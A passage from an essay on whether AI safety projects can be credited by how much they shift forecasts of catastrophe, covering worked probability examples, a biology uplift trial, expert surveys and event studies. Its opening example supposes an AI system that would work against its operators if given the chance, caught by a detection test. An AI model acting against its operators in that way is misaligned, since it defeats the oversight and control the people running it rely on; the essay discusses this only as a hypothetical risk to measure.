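Many studies do lead to action, and an example with made-up numbers shows how that affects their credit. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, perhaps because it would work against its operators given the opportunity. If it is dangerous, the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If not, the risk is 2.5%. The forecast is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. The risk is actually either 40% or 2.5%, and the 10% figure reflects the forecasters' uncertainty about which.

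Researchers develop a test that catches a dangerous system 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for a safe one 10% of the time. Out of 100 such systems, 20 would be dangerous and 80 safe, so the test would catch 18 dangerous systems and give eight false alarms. Since 18 of the 26 alarms are real, an alarm raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 20% to 69%, and the forecast of catastrophe from 10% to 28.5%. Only two of the 74 systems that pass are dangerous, so a pass lowers the forecast to 3.5%. The average forecast, weighted by how often each result occurs, is 0.26 × 28.5% + 0.74 × 3.5%, which is still 10%. If nobody acts on the result, the test doesn't reduce the risk.

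Suppose instead that the company responds to every alarm by adding controls, which halve the 40% risk from a dangerous system and do not change the risk from a safe one. After an alarm, the forecast is 14.6%. The average forecast over both test results is 6.4%, so the test and the response together reduce the risk by 3.6 percentage points.

| Test result | Chance | Forecast if nobody acts | Forecast if the company acts | Change from the original 10% | Risk really removed |
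|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 26% | 28.5% | 14.6% | up 4.6 points | 13.8 points |
| No alarm | 74% | 3.5% | 3.5% | down 6.5 points | none |
| Average | | 10% | 6.4% | down 3.6 points | 3.6 points |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the last digit.)

The test reduces risk only when it raises an alarm, but the forecast after an alarm is 14.6%, which is higher than before the test. A funder who scores projects by the change in the forecast would subtract 4.6 points from the researchers' score for a warning that removed 13.8 points of risk. When there is no alarm, the funder would credit them with 6.5 points, although the system is exactly as dangerous as it was before the test.

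The errors do cancel over many similar projects. If a funder supported hundreds of tests like this one and counted both rises and falls, the average would be a fall of 3.6 points, which is the true reduction. But most funders can't take money back from a grantee whose test raised the forecast. If they pay for falls and ignore rises, they pay for 6.5 points in 74% of cases, an average of about 4.8 points per test. They would pay the same amount if the company ignored every alarm, because the payments all come from tests that found nothing.

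### Work that forecasters already expect

The average of 3.6 points is also right only if forecasters didn't know about the test at first. They began at 10% because they hadn't accounted for the chance that someone would detect the danger and respond to it. Forecasters who knew that the researchers would run the test and the company would act on an alarm would have said 6.4% from the start.

From there, an alarm raises the forecast by 8.2 points and a pass lowers it by 2.9. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel exactly. The test removes as much risk as it did before, but its average credit is now zero. Conservation of expected evidence therefore limits credit for influence as well as for information. Once forecasters expect a project to make the world safer, their forecast already includes its benefit, and the project then changes the forecast only through news of how well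 it went.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Let *N* be the forecast without a project, *W* the average forecast with it, and *q* the chance that forecasters give to its going ahead. Before anyone knows, a coherent forecast is

*q* × *W* + (1 − *q*) × *N*.

If the project goes ahead, the forecast falls on average by (1 − *q*) × (*N* − *W*). With a 50% chance that the test would happen, the starting forecast is 8.2%, and the researchers get credit for 1.8 points, half of the reduction in risk they achieved. If the project loses its funding, the forecast rises by 1.8 points, so a project that never began would show up as an increase in risk.

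Crediting projects by how much they change forecasts favours surprises. A well-known team that does valuable work every year would get little credit, because forecasters already expect that work, while an unknown team doing the same work would get nearly full credit. This makes the measure a poor guide for donors, who may want to keep funding the well-known team because it is reliable.

A crowd forecast of AI catastrophe already includes a guess about how much money the AI safety field will get and how well researchers and governments will spend it. If they do as well as the crowd expects, the forecast may stay flat for years. A flat forecast therefore isn't evidence that the work has failed, and a falling one could mean that AI developers have been more careful, or AI less dangerous, than the crowd expected.

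A before-and-after comparison gives the right answer only when forecasters who knew nothing about the test learn, all at once, that it will happen and that the company will act on an alarm. Their forecast then falls from 10% to 6.4%, which is the true reduction, before anyone has run the test. In practice, forecasters hear about projects gradually and doubt some of what they hear. A with-and-without comparison avoids this problem, but forecasters have to answer before the result comes in, or they may again count an alarm against the project.

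### A trial that lowered forecasts

The Active Site trial of AI help for laboratory novices is a real example of the difference between information and influence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques, and about four in five were undergraduates. They worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025, with equipment but no protocols and no one to ask. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that can't replicate on its own. For the group with AI, the developers' safety filters were off. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

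Four of the 77 people with AI completed all the core tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The forecasters' median prediction was equivalent to about 21 successes in the AI group. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the forecasters greatly overestimated what novices with AI could do in eight weeks.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI gave no help. With so few successes in either group, the results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. They had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

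Other measures looked slightly better for AI. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers chose a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility that AI made success less likely. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the results give "some confidence" that there was no large effect, and they apply only to the models of mid-2025.

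After seeing these results, 30 of the 65 forecasters who answered the second survey kept their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, but the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues reported a similar shift among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately. Six lowered their forecast, eight kept it and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

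It is reasonable that so many people didn't change their forecasts. The survey counted accidental releases, such as a leak from a professional laboratory, as well as deliberate attacks. A forecaster who thought accidents were the main danger would have learned little from a trial on novices. The trial may not have caused all of the falls, because the forecasters also saw one another's predictions before answering again, and their second answers were much closer together.

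Whatever made the forecasters change their estimates, running the trial didn't make an epidemic less likely. People learned something about the risk, but the AI models were as capable on the last day as they would have been without the trial, and nobody who might cause an outbreak became less able to do so.

A funder who valued the trial by how much the median moved would nevertheless credit it with a tenth of a percentage point, or 10 basis points. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. That is $190,000 per basis point, about a twenty-eighth of the price that NunoSempere calculated would be a bargain funders should seize. The two figures aren't equivalent, because NunoSempere's price was for existential risk, which is far worse than an outbreak that kills 100,000 people. Even so, the trial would look like a cheap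 way to reduce the risk of an outbreak, although it didn't change that risk.

The credit could easily have been a penalty. The forecasters' median would be 0.7% if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from AI. Suppose someone whose forecast is now 0.3% would also move to 0.7% after that result, and gives it a 10% chance. To be consistent, they would have to lower their forecast to about 0.26% after any other result. The team running the trial would then have a 90% chance of a small credit and a 10% chance of a penalty about nine times as large. The team would receive the largest penalty for its most alarming finding, even though that finding would give governments and companies the best reason to act.

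### The same trial, read again

A forecast that falls after new information can rise again when someone looks at that information more closely. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models to find out whether novices had failed because they lacked practical skill, which no chatbot could give them, or because the models had given them bad advice.

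The reanalysis focused on the DNA assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, a success rate of 21%, so lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and, according to the notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate for the practical part was 41%.

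Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the people who chose badly might have failed in the laboratory anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. They also found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, published a few months after the trial, reports that Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, also said newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences.

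The survey question was about 2028, when novices will have access to much better models than those in the trial. The reanalysis is therefore a good reason to find the trial less reassuring. If forecasters responded by moving from 0.2% back to 0.3%, a funder who scored studies by before-and-after movements would have to give the reanalysis a score of minus 10 basis points. But reanalyzing old notebooks doesn't make an epidemic more likely, just as the trial didn't make one less likely. The two studies' combined score would be zero, although people would understand the danger better than they did before the trial.

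### How the trial could still change the risk

The trial could make an epidemic less likely if it leads someone to make a better decision. Luca Righetti, the trial's other senior author, argues in the piece for METR that the result helps because it led several people to lower their estimates and settled a dispute about how many novices could do this work. If a future trial finds that AI raises the success rate by 15 percentage points, policymakers will have a baseline to compare it with. Part of the trial's value therefore depends on later trials. Active Site had scheduled a follow-up for later in 2026, according to Hindustan Times.

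Righetti proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out during the Active Site trial. Companies would continue to use quick written tests at each release, and the slower trials would show whether those tests could be trusted. If a trial found a serious problem, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it still controlled, but not on a release it couldn't take back.

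The response also has to be ready in time. Filters that block dangerous biology questions probably take months to develop, so Righetti wants companies to build them before a trial shows an urgent need and to decide in advance which results would trigger their use. In the made-up example, the company could halve the risk after an alarm only because it already had controls that worked. Without them, the risk would have stayed at 28.5% even though the warning was well-founded.

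Suppose a future trial does find a large effect, and the outbreak forecast rises from 0.3% to 0.7%. AI companies and governments respond with safeguards like those that Williams and colleagues asked experts about, and the forecast falls to 0.4%. The safeguards prompted by the trial cut the forecast by 0.3 percentage points, but it is still 0.1 points higher than when the trial began. Someone comparing only the first and last numbers would conclude that the trial had increased the risk.

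A reassuring result can also be useful if it lets people spend their effort elsewhere. Rodriguez and colleagues, quoted in *November 2026 links* (Turner, 2026), argue that the biosecurity field should set its priorities by what actually stops novices. If practical skill is an insurmountable barrier, the field should worry more about trained insiders and about AI agents that place orders with commercial laboratories. If the barrier was mostly bad advice from chatbots, novices will become more dangerous as the advice improves. A reassuring result could also justify loosening filters that wrongly block legitimate scientific questions.

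But a reassuring result can do harm if people relax too much. Suppose the made-up test finds nothing, and the company responds by dropping a routine precaution, which doubles the ordinary risk from 2.5% to 5%. The total risk is now 5.9%, when it would have been 3.5% with the precaution. The forecast has still fallen 4.1 points from the original 10%, so the researchers get credit for a test that led to a more dangerous world.

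Torres and Righetti, who co-authored the trial, emphasise different lessons from it in the Hindustan Times article. Torres says the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background, while Righetti warns against dismissing the fact that some novices succeeded. Both readings fit the data, but a company that listened only to Torres might loosen its safeguards sooner than one that listened only to Righetti. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

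To estimate how much risk the trial removed, a forecaster would need the chance that it changes somebody's decision and the effect of that decision on the risk. Suppose the trial had a 10% chance of leading to better safeguards, and those safeguards would lower the risk of an outbreak in 2028 by 0.1 percentage points. The trial would then have reduced the expected risk by one basis point, a tenth of the credit it would get from the fall in the median. Both inputs are invented, but a funder could ask forecasters to estimate them before the next trial starts. Parry and colleagues report questions about what forecasters would believe after different results, but not about what companies and governments would do.

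## Are the estimates precise enough to show one project's effect?

Comparing forecasts with and without a project avoids many of these problems, but only if forecasters can detect the difference in risk. A good AI safety project might lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, but well-informed people disagree about the total risk by tens of percentage points, and many would give a different number if asked again.

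### What people estimate now

The most recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. It defines an AI catastrophe as AI causing more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million today) to die within five years. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

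The estimates are much higher where the question covers smaller disasters or the respondents are more worried. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The host, the physicist Greg Kestin, polled the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) compares the audience's answers with those of AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The best source for superforecasters' and the public's estimates of extinction is still the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, discusses the tournament in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024).

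| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | median 2% (slow AI progress) or 10% (rapid) |
| The same experts | The same event, by 2030 | median 0.08% (slow) or 1% (rapid) |
| LEAP panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, by 2050 | median 62% (experts), 70% (superforecasters), 35% (public) |
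| 272 experts, late 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | AI with dangerous capabilities causes, for example, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by late 2030 | mean 21.5% |
| 89 people at the Harvard talk, March 2026, before it began | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, if AI companies go largely unimpeded | median between 40% and 60% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
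| Tournament and public survey, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | median 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters), 2% (public) |

Much of the gap between surveys' estimates comes from which events they count. The LEAP experts gave a 62% chance of an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens by then, will happen by 2031. Together, these imply a probability of about 16% by 2031, not far from the 21.5% in the study by Saeri and colleagues, which also counted events with $100 billion in losses. But the LEAP experts' median probability for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2030 was at most 1%.

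Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 10–20% for the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. These numbers are hard to compare because many experts don't give a deadline, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe.

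Even when everyone answers the same question, the summary figure depends on the method used to combine the answers. The 2023 researchers' mean was 1,120 basis points (11.2 percentage points) higher than their median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Reporting the mean one year and the median the next would show a fall of that size even if nobody had changed their mind.

### How the question changes the answer

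Karger describes an experiment with several hundred members of the public, whom the Institute recruited through Prolific. When asked for percentages, they gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. The researchers later showed the same people eight or ten rare events with their probabilities, such as the one-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median for extinction caused by AI fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower, and the median for extinction from any cause fell to one in 15 million.

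The wide range of risk estimates is a serious problem for anyone who wants to measure a project in basis points. If the risk is 2%, removing one basis point reduces it by a two-hundredth. If the risk is one in 30 million, no project could remove a basis point, because a basis point is 3,000 times the whole risk.

It is unclear which answer better reflects what people believed. The researchers changed both the format and the examples, and either change could have lowered the estimates. In a follow-up they left out the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number on the new list. Karger says these people may be badly miscalibrated, or may only want to say that the risk is very low. People can also give estimates that are too high. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about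 15%.

As of Karger's 2024 interview, the Institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less than the public's, since they have thought about these risks before and use probabilities more often. But the public's answers changed so much that even a small fraction of the effect would matter. If odds made experts say 2% instead of 3%, their estimate would fall by 100 basis points.

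Smaller differences in wording can also change the result. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, originally said that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. The experts had actually predicted what share of the panel would say in December 2030 that the rapid scenario matched reality best. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win the election. The Institute corrected the text, but anyone comparing the original 23% with a later probability would have been comparing different things.

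Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their scale of harm could push some risks above or below a 10% chance of catastrophe. The scale also equates "authoritarian lock-in", a permanent dictatorship, with a million deaths, though the researchers suggest that 100 million might be a closer match. The Harvard poll asked people to assume that AI companies face little outside interference, which Kestin and Soares say may have raised the estimates. That assumption would also make the poll unsuitable for valuing a campaign for regulation, since it implies that such a campaign had largely failed.

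### Who answers

The choice of panel can affect an estimate as much as the choice of question. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists in the 2022 tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Suppose every expert says 3% and every superforecaster says 0.38%, which were the groups' final medians. In a mixed panel of 400 people, replacing two superforecasters with two experts would raise the average by 1.3 basis points, more than enough to hide the effect of a project that lowered the risk by one basis point.

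The track records of experts and superforecasters don't show which group to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both underestimated AI progress, and both did much better than educated members of the public.

The mix of professions seems to matter less. LEAP's organisers compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy experts on questions about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, which is close to what chance would produce. So a panel may not need a careful balance of professions, but it does need a balance of people who are and aren't worried about AI, and it needs to keep the same members from one survey to the next.

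Anyone could take part in a prediction market, but it can't pay the winners if the question is about extinction. Suppose a contract pays a dollar if AI wipes out humanity by 2100, and it sells for ten cents. Someone who thinks the risk is 30% should want to buy it, but they won't be alive to collect if it pays out. A seller keeps the ten cents as long as humanity survives. Worried traders therefore have little reason to push the price up, and it could stay low whatever the risk. Kendiukhov, in *AI Doom Markets*, lists several such questions on Manifold. A commenter points out that because traders can't gain from "yes", many of these markets act as polls in which people with more play money have more votes. Many also have little trading. Polls on forecasting platforms have a similar problem. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* quotes Linch, who proposed the Basis Fund,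 on the Metaculus questions about extinction. Some forecasters had joked about betting low because nobody would be around to score a wrong answer, and Linch thought that a single comment Linch made had arguably changed the crowd's estimates by about 10%.

### How much one person's answer moves

A project's effect has to be distinguishable from the changes people would make to their answers anyway. To measure those changes, researchers would have to ask people the same question twice, a short time apart, with nothing relevant happening in between. In the two closest examples, people had real reasons to change their minds.

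The Harvard poll was taken before and after about an hour of talk and discussion. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 stayed in the same answer range, 29 moved up and six moved down. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares don't report how much the individual changes varied, but their figures imply a standard deviation of at least about 11 points for those changes. They scored each answer at the middle of its range, so the smallest possible move counted as ten points, and the 29 rises and six falls together produced an average rise of 6.4 points.

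That overstates ordinary noise, because Soares was trying to change people's minds and the wide ranges turn a move from 39% to 41% into a jump of 20 points. People whose estimates are near zero also have less room to move. People who knew the subject better changed less often: 80% of the ten self-described experts and 75% of those who had heard a great deal about the arguments stayed in the same range, compared with 40% of those who had heard a little. A funder would therefore do better to ask people who already know the arguments.

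The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers over a longer gap. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, LEAP asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The experts' answers rose by 0.2 levels on average, but 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a full level and 11% lowered it by more than a full level. If the changes follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 0.9 levels, more than four times the average rise among experts. Some of these changes are a reasonable response to nine months of AI news, but people drew opposite conclusions from that news.

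News about AI's speed could easily change forecasts more than one project does. The LEAP experts' median forecast of catastrophe for 2100 is eight percentage points higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. A forecaster who shifts one percentage point of probability from slow to rapid progress should therefore raise their forecast of catastrophe by roughly 0.08 percentage points, or eight basis points.

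### Small probabilities in large steps

People also tend to use round numbers. Six of the seven medians that the Institute published for AI catastrophe and for catastrophe from any cause are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% or 15%, and the other is 0.08%. Someone who has settled on 10% is unlikely to answer 9.99% after hearing about a good project. They will probably say 10% again, or perhaps 9% if the project impresses them. An answer of 9% would credit the project with 100 times its real effect.

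Averaging can partly solve this. In a panel of 300 people who answer in whole percentages, the mean would fall by one basis point if three people lowered their answers by one percentage point and nobody else changed theirs. But three people could easily do that for reasons unrelated to the project. A median would be worse, because it usually wouldn't move.

Fine distinctions between probabilities can still be useful. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which studies early warnings of mass atrocities, that scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate and lose information, especially from the best forecasters. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said precise numbers improved accuracy especially for very rare events. This is good evidence against forcing people to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", but it doesn't show that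 anyone can tell 10% from 9.99%.

Asking about a risk can also bias the forecast. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute explains that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero, but overestimate it when asked to think about it. A funder who asks forecasters about a project to prevent one particular AI disaster draws their attention to that disaster, so they might overestimate both the danger and the benefit of preventing it.

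### How many forecasters it would take

A standard formula shows how many people a survey needs to detect a shift. Suppose each person gives an estimate with the project and another without it. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the differences between people's two estimates, and let *δ* be the true average difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no shift, the survey needs about

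*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Assume that *σ* is one percentage point. For a project worth one basis point, *δ* is 0.01 points, so *n* = 7.84 × 10,000, or about 78,000 people. A law that lowers the risk by a full percentage point would need only eight, or about ten after a correction for the small sample.

The number of people needed is proportional to the square of *σ*/*δ*, so detecting an effect a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people. The table also shows the results for a *σ* of a tenth of a point and for one of 11 points, as in the Harvard poll.

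| True fall in risk | Example | *σ* = 0.1 points | *σ* = 1 point | *σ* = 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | a large policy | a handful | 8 | 950 |
| 0.1 points | ten good projects together | 8 | 780 | 95,000 |
| 0.01 points (one basis point) | one good project | 780 | 78,000 | 9.5 million |
| 0.001 points (ten microdooms) | one career, in Jurkovic's linear model | 78,000 | 7.8 million | 950 million |

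LEAP has about 340 experts. If *σ* is one percentage point, they could reliably detect a shift of 15 basis points or more, which is enough to detect the effects of some laws and industry-wide safeguards but not of most grants. Under the same assumption, the 46 experts in the biorisk study could detect an average shift half as large as the 85 basis points they credited to safeguards. Forecasters could therefore help decide whether a large policy is worth having, even if they can't say which of two campaign groups deserves the credit for it.

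There aren't 78,000 specialists in AI risk to survey. A funder could find that many members of the public, but the public's answers changed 600,000-fold with the format, and the public did worse than experts and superforecasters on the tournament's questions. The survey would also cost far more than most of the grants.

A larger sample also reduces only random error, not mistakes that the forecasters share. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that these risks have no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events from which to calculate how often they happen. The essay objects to using the probabilities in public policy but accepts that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. Donors are private decision makers, but the lack of a reference class is as much a problem for them as for governments.

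### How to reduce the noise

The 78,000 figure already includes the largest available reduction in sample size, which comes from asking each person both questions. If one group estimated the risk with the project and a separate group estimated it without, and the estimates had a standard deviation of ten points, each group would need nearly 16 million people. When the same person answers both questions, their general optimism or pessimism affects both answers and mostly cancels out. If that reduces *σ* to one point, the total number of people needed falls by a factor of 400.

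For a small project, *σ* might be much smaller than one point, since most people would give the same number twice. But that wouldn't necessarily help, because the survey could detect a shift caused by the wording of the question. If one person in 50 lowers their answer by a point because the wording suggests they should, the average falls by two basis points even if the project does nothing.

Funders could also ask directly how many chances in 10,000 a project would take off the risk, so nobody would have to write 9.99%. The public's experience with odds shows that the format can change answers enormously, so someone would have to check which format is more accurate. Researchers can do that with rare events whose frequency they know, such as deaths from lightning. Karger says that a study by his colleague Pavel Atanasov was finding that some ways of asking produce more accurate forecasts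 of unlikely events, but it had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger didn't say how large the improvement was. Forecasters could also practise on these questions and see how far off they were, which might help them tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. It is less clear that practice would help them judge the effect of a research grant, because no one can give them the right answers.

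Asking forecasters only which of two projects would lower the risk more avoids the problem of small effects, because the number of people a survey needs then depends on how much they agree, not on how large the effects are. If 60% of informed people would choose project A over project B, a survey of about 200 has an 80% chance of showing that the majority isn't due to luck. The COVID tournament is encouraging because its two teams ranked the policies similarly even though their forecasts of total deaths were far too low. Karger suspects that people who disagree about the size of AI risk might still agree on sensible policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm.

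However, a donor can't tell from a ranking alone whether the best project is worth its cost. To work that out, forecasters could compare each project with a large policy whose effect they can estimate. If they think a law would cut the risk by one percentage point and a campaign would cut it by a hundredth as much, the campaign would cut the risk by one basis point. But if half of them say a hundredth and the other half say a thousandth, the campaign's effect is uncertain by a factor of ten.

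## Can a change be traced to one project?

Even when a forecast changes by much more than the noise, evaluators still have to work out why. AI news arrives every week, many groups work on the same problems, and forecasters rarely explain why they changed their minds. Economists face a similar problem when they ask why a share price fell, so their usual method is the natural one to try first.

### Event studies

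An event study uses market prices to measure how one event affected the value of a firm, as MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, explains. Researchers choose an event with a known date, such as the announcement of a merger. They use an earlier period to estimate how the share normally moves, and then subtract that normal movement from what happened in a short window around the announcement:

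abnormal change = actual change − change expected without the event.

If a share that usually tracks the market falls 5% on a day when the market falls 2%, analysts attribute the other three percentage points to that day's announcement.

To apply this to AI safety, an analyst would replace the share price with a forecast of catastrophe and the merger with a new law or a published study. The event has to be a surprise with a known date, because forecasters who expected it will already have adjusted. The forecast has to respond within days, and nothing else important can happen in the meantime. *Confounders in Event Studies*, part of an online statistics guide, repeats the advice to exclude any firm that had another major event, such as an earnings report or a new chief executive, within a two-day window. A finance researcher can do this and still have many firms to study, but there is only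 one forecast of AI catastrophe for the whole world, so an analyst can't exclude it because of other news.

The length of the window matters even when an event is a surprise and the market reacts quickly. In 2026 the Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American firm. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that the market's probability of Anthropic reaching a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%. An analyst would attribute a 14-point drop to the declaration if the window ended at the low point, but only seven points if it ended a little later. Another market, on Anthropic's value when it goes public, fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and recovered completely in a day or two.

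Traders also gave the designation only about a 28% chance of surviving. Assuming it would hurt Anthropic only if it survived, a seven-point fall implies that a lasting designation would cause a 25-point fall. Changes in forecasts of AI risk would likewise understate the effect of a successful project while its success was still in doubt.

### Is there a series to test?

No public series of AI catastrophe forecasts from 2023 to 2026 appears good enough for an event study. The forecasting platform Metaculus has had questions about global catastrophes since 2018. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a summary dated September 2023, these had received around 5,000 predictions, or about three a day across nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, AI and nanotechnology. A one-day event would barely show up in so few predictions. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI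 catastrophe before 2300* (2022) had 66 forecasters at one count, and its forecasts are of when the last human would die, not of how likely a catastrophe is.

Forecasters also disagree so widely that the crowd's estimate could shift if a few of them joined or left. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* describes a Metaculus question on whether an extreme AI disaster would wipe out most of humanity. The crowd's estimate was 50%, but the lower and upper quantiles of the individual answers were 15% and 87.5%. Manifold's extinction markets, which behave more like polls, are no better. Expert surveys such as LEAP have better questions, but their rounds are months apart.

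The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration shows how hard it can be to trace a change in forecasts to one project. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, just after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. The 11 worried participants' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the 11 sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

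These forecasts don't work as an event study of GPT-4, because the first one came after the release. The window was also two months long, and the participants spent it arguing with one another about AI. The organisers did ask people why they had changed their minds, which a price series can't show. But many journalists, campaigners and officials, as well as OpenAI itself, contributed to "more attention", so the five-point change can't be credited to any one of them.

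The Harvard poll comes closest to isolating a single cause, since Soares's talk almost certainly caused the rise in the audience's estimates. But that rise doesn't mean the talk made the world more dangerous.

### An event study of bond yields

Financial markets react quickly enough for an event study, and economists have used them to look for beliefs about extreme AI outcomes. People who expect to die soon or become very rich have less reason to save, so long-term interest rates should rise if investors come to expect either outcome. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) describes a study by Andrews and Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around the release of leading AI models. The 2023 and 2024 releases together left yields about 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. This could mean that investors' yearly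 probability of "bliss or doom" fell by three percentage points in total, or that they expected slower growth in consumption.

The releases Andrews and Farboodi studied were nearly all closed models, which their developers keep private. Björkegren added more open-weight models, which anyone can download, for a total of 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025. Yields fell by about a tenth of a percentage point around the typical closed release and rose by about as much around the typical open one, and the pooled effect was roughly zero. An analyst's conclusion about whether AI progress had changed the odds of catastrophe would therefore depend on which models the analyst included.

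Timing was also a problem for the study because the periods it examined around each release overlap. Both analyses use a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, partly because news leaks. Each window covers 31 trading days, so the 47 windows total 1,457 days in a period that had only about 700, and the average day falls in about two windows. Björkegren uses a regression to separate the effects of overlapping releases, assuming that those effects add up. The results also depend on release dates being unrelated to anything else that moves bond yields.

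For a donor to AI safety, the biggest problem is that yields move in the same direction whether extinction or universal wealth becomes more likely. A fall in yields could therefore come from a project that made extinction less likely or from a discovery that made universal wealth less likely. Björkegren also notes that forecasters were bringing forward their dates for artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people) during the same releases, which ought to have made extreme outcomes seem more likely and pushed yields up.

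### When a useful treaty looks harmful

Conditional forecasts seem to avoid the need for a period when nothing else affects the forecast, because forecasters compare two possible futures at once. *Quick proposal* suggests using prediction markets to do this for grants. For each application, traders would bet on some measure of success if the grant goes ahead and if it does not. A funder would then pay for the projects with the largest gaps between the two predictions until the money ran out. This is a form of *futarchy*, the use of conditional markets to make decisions.

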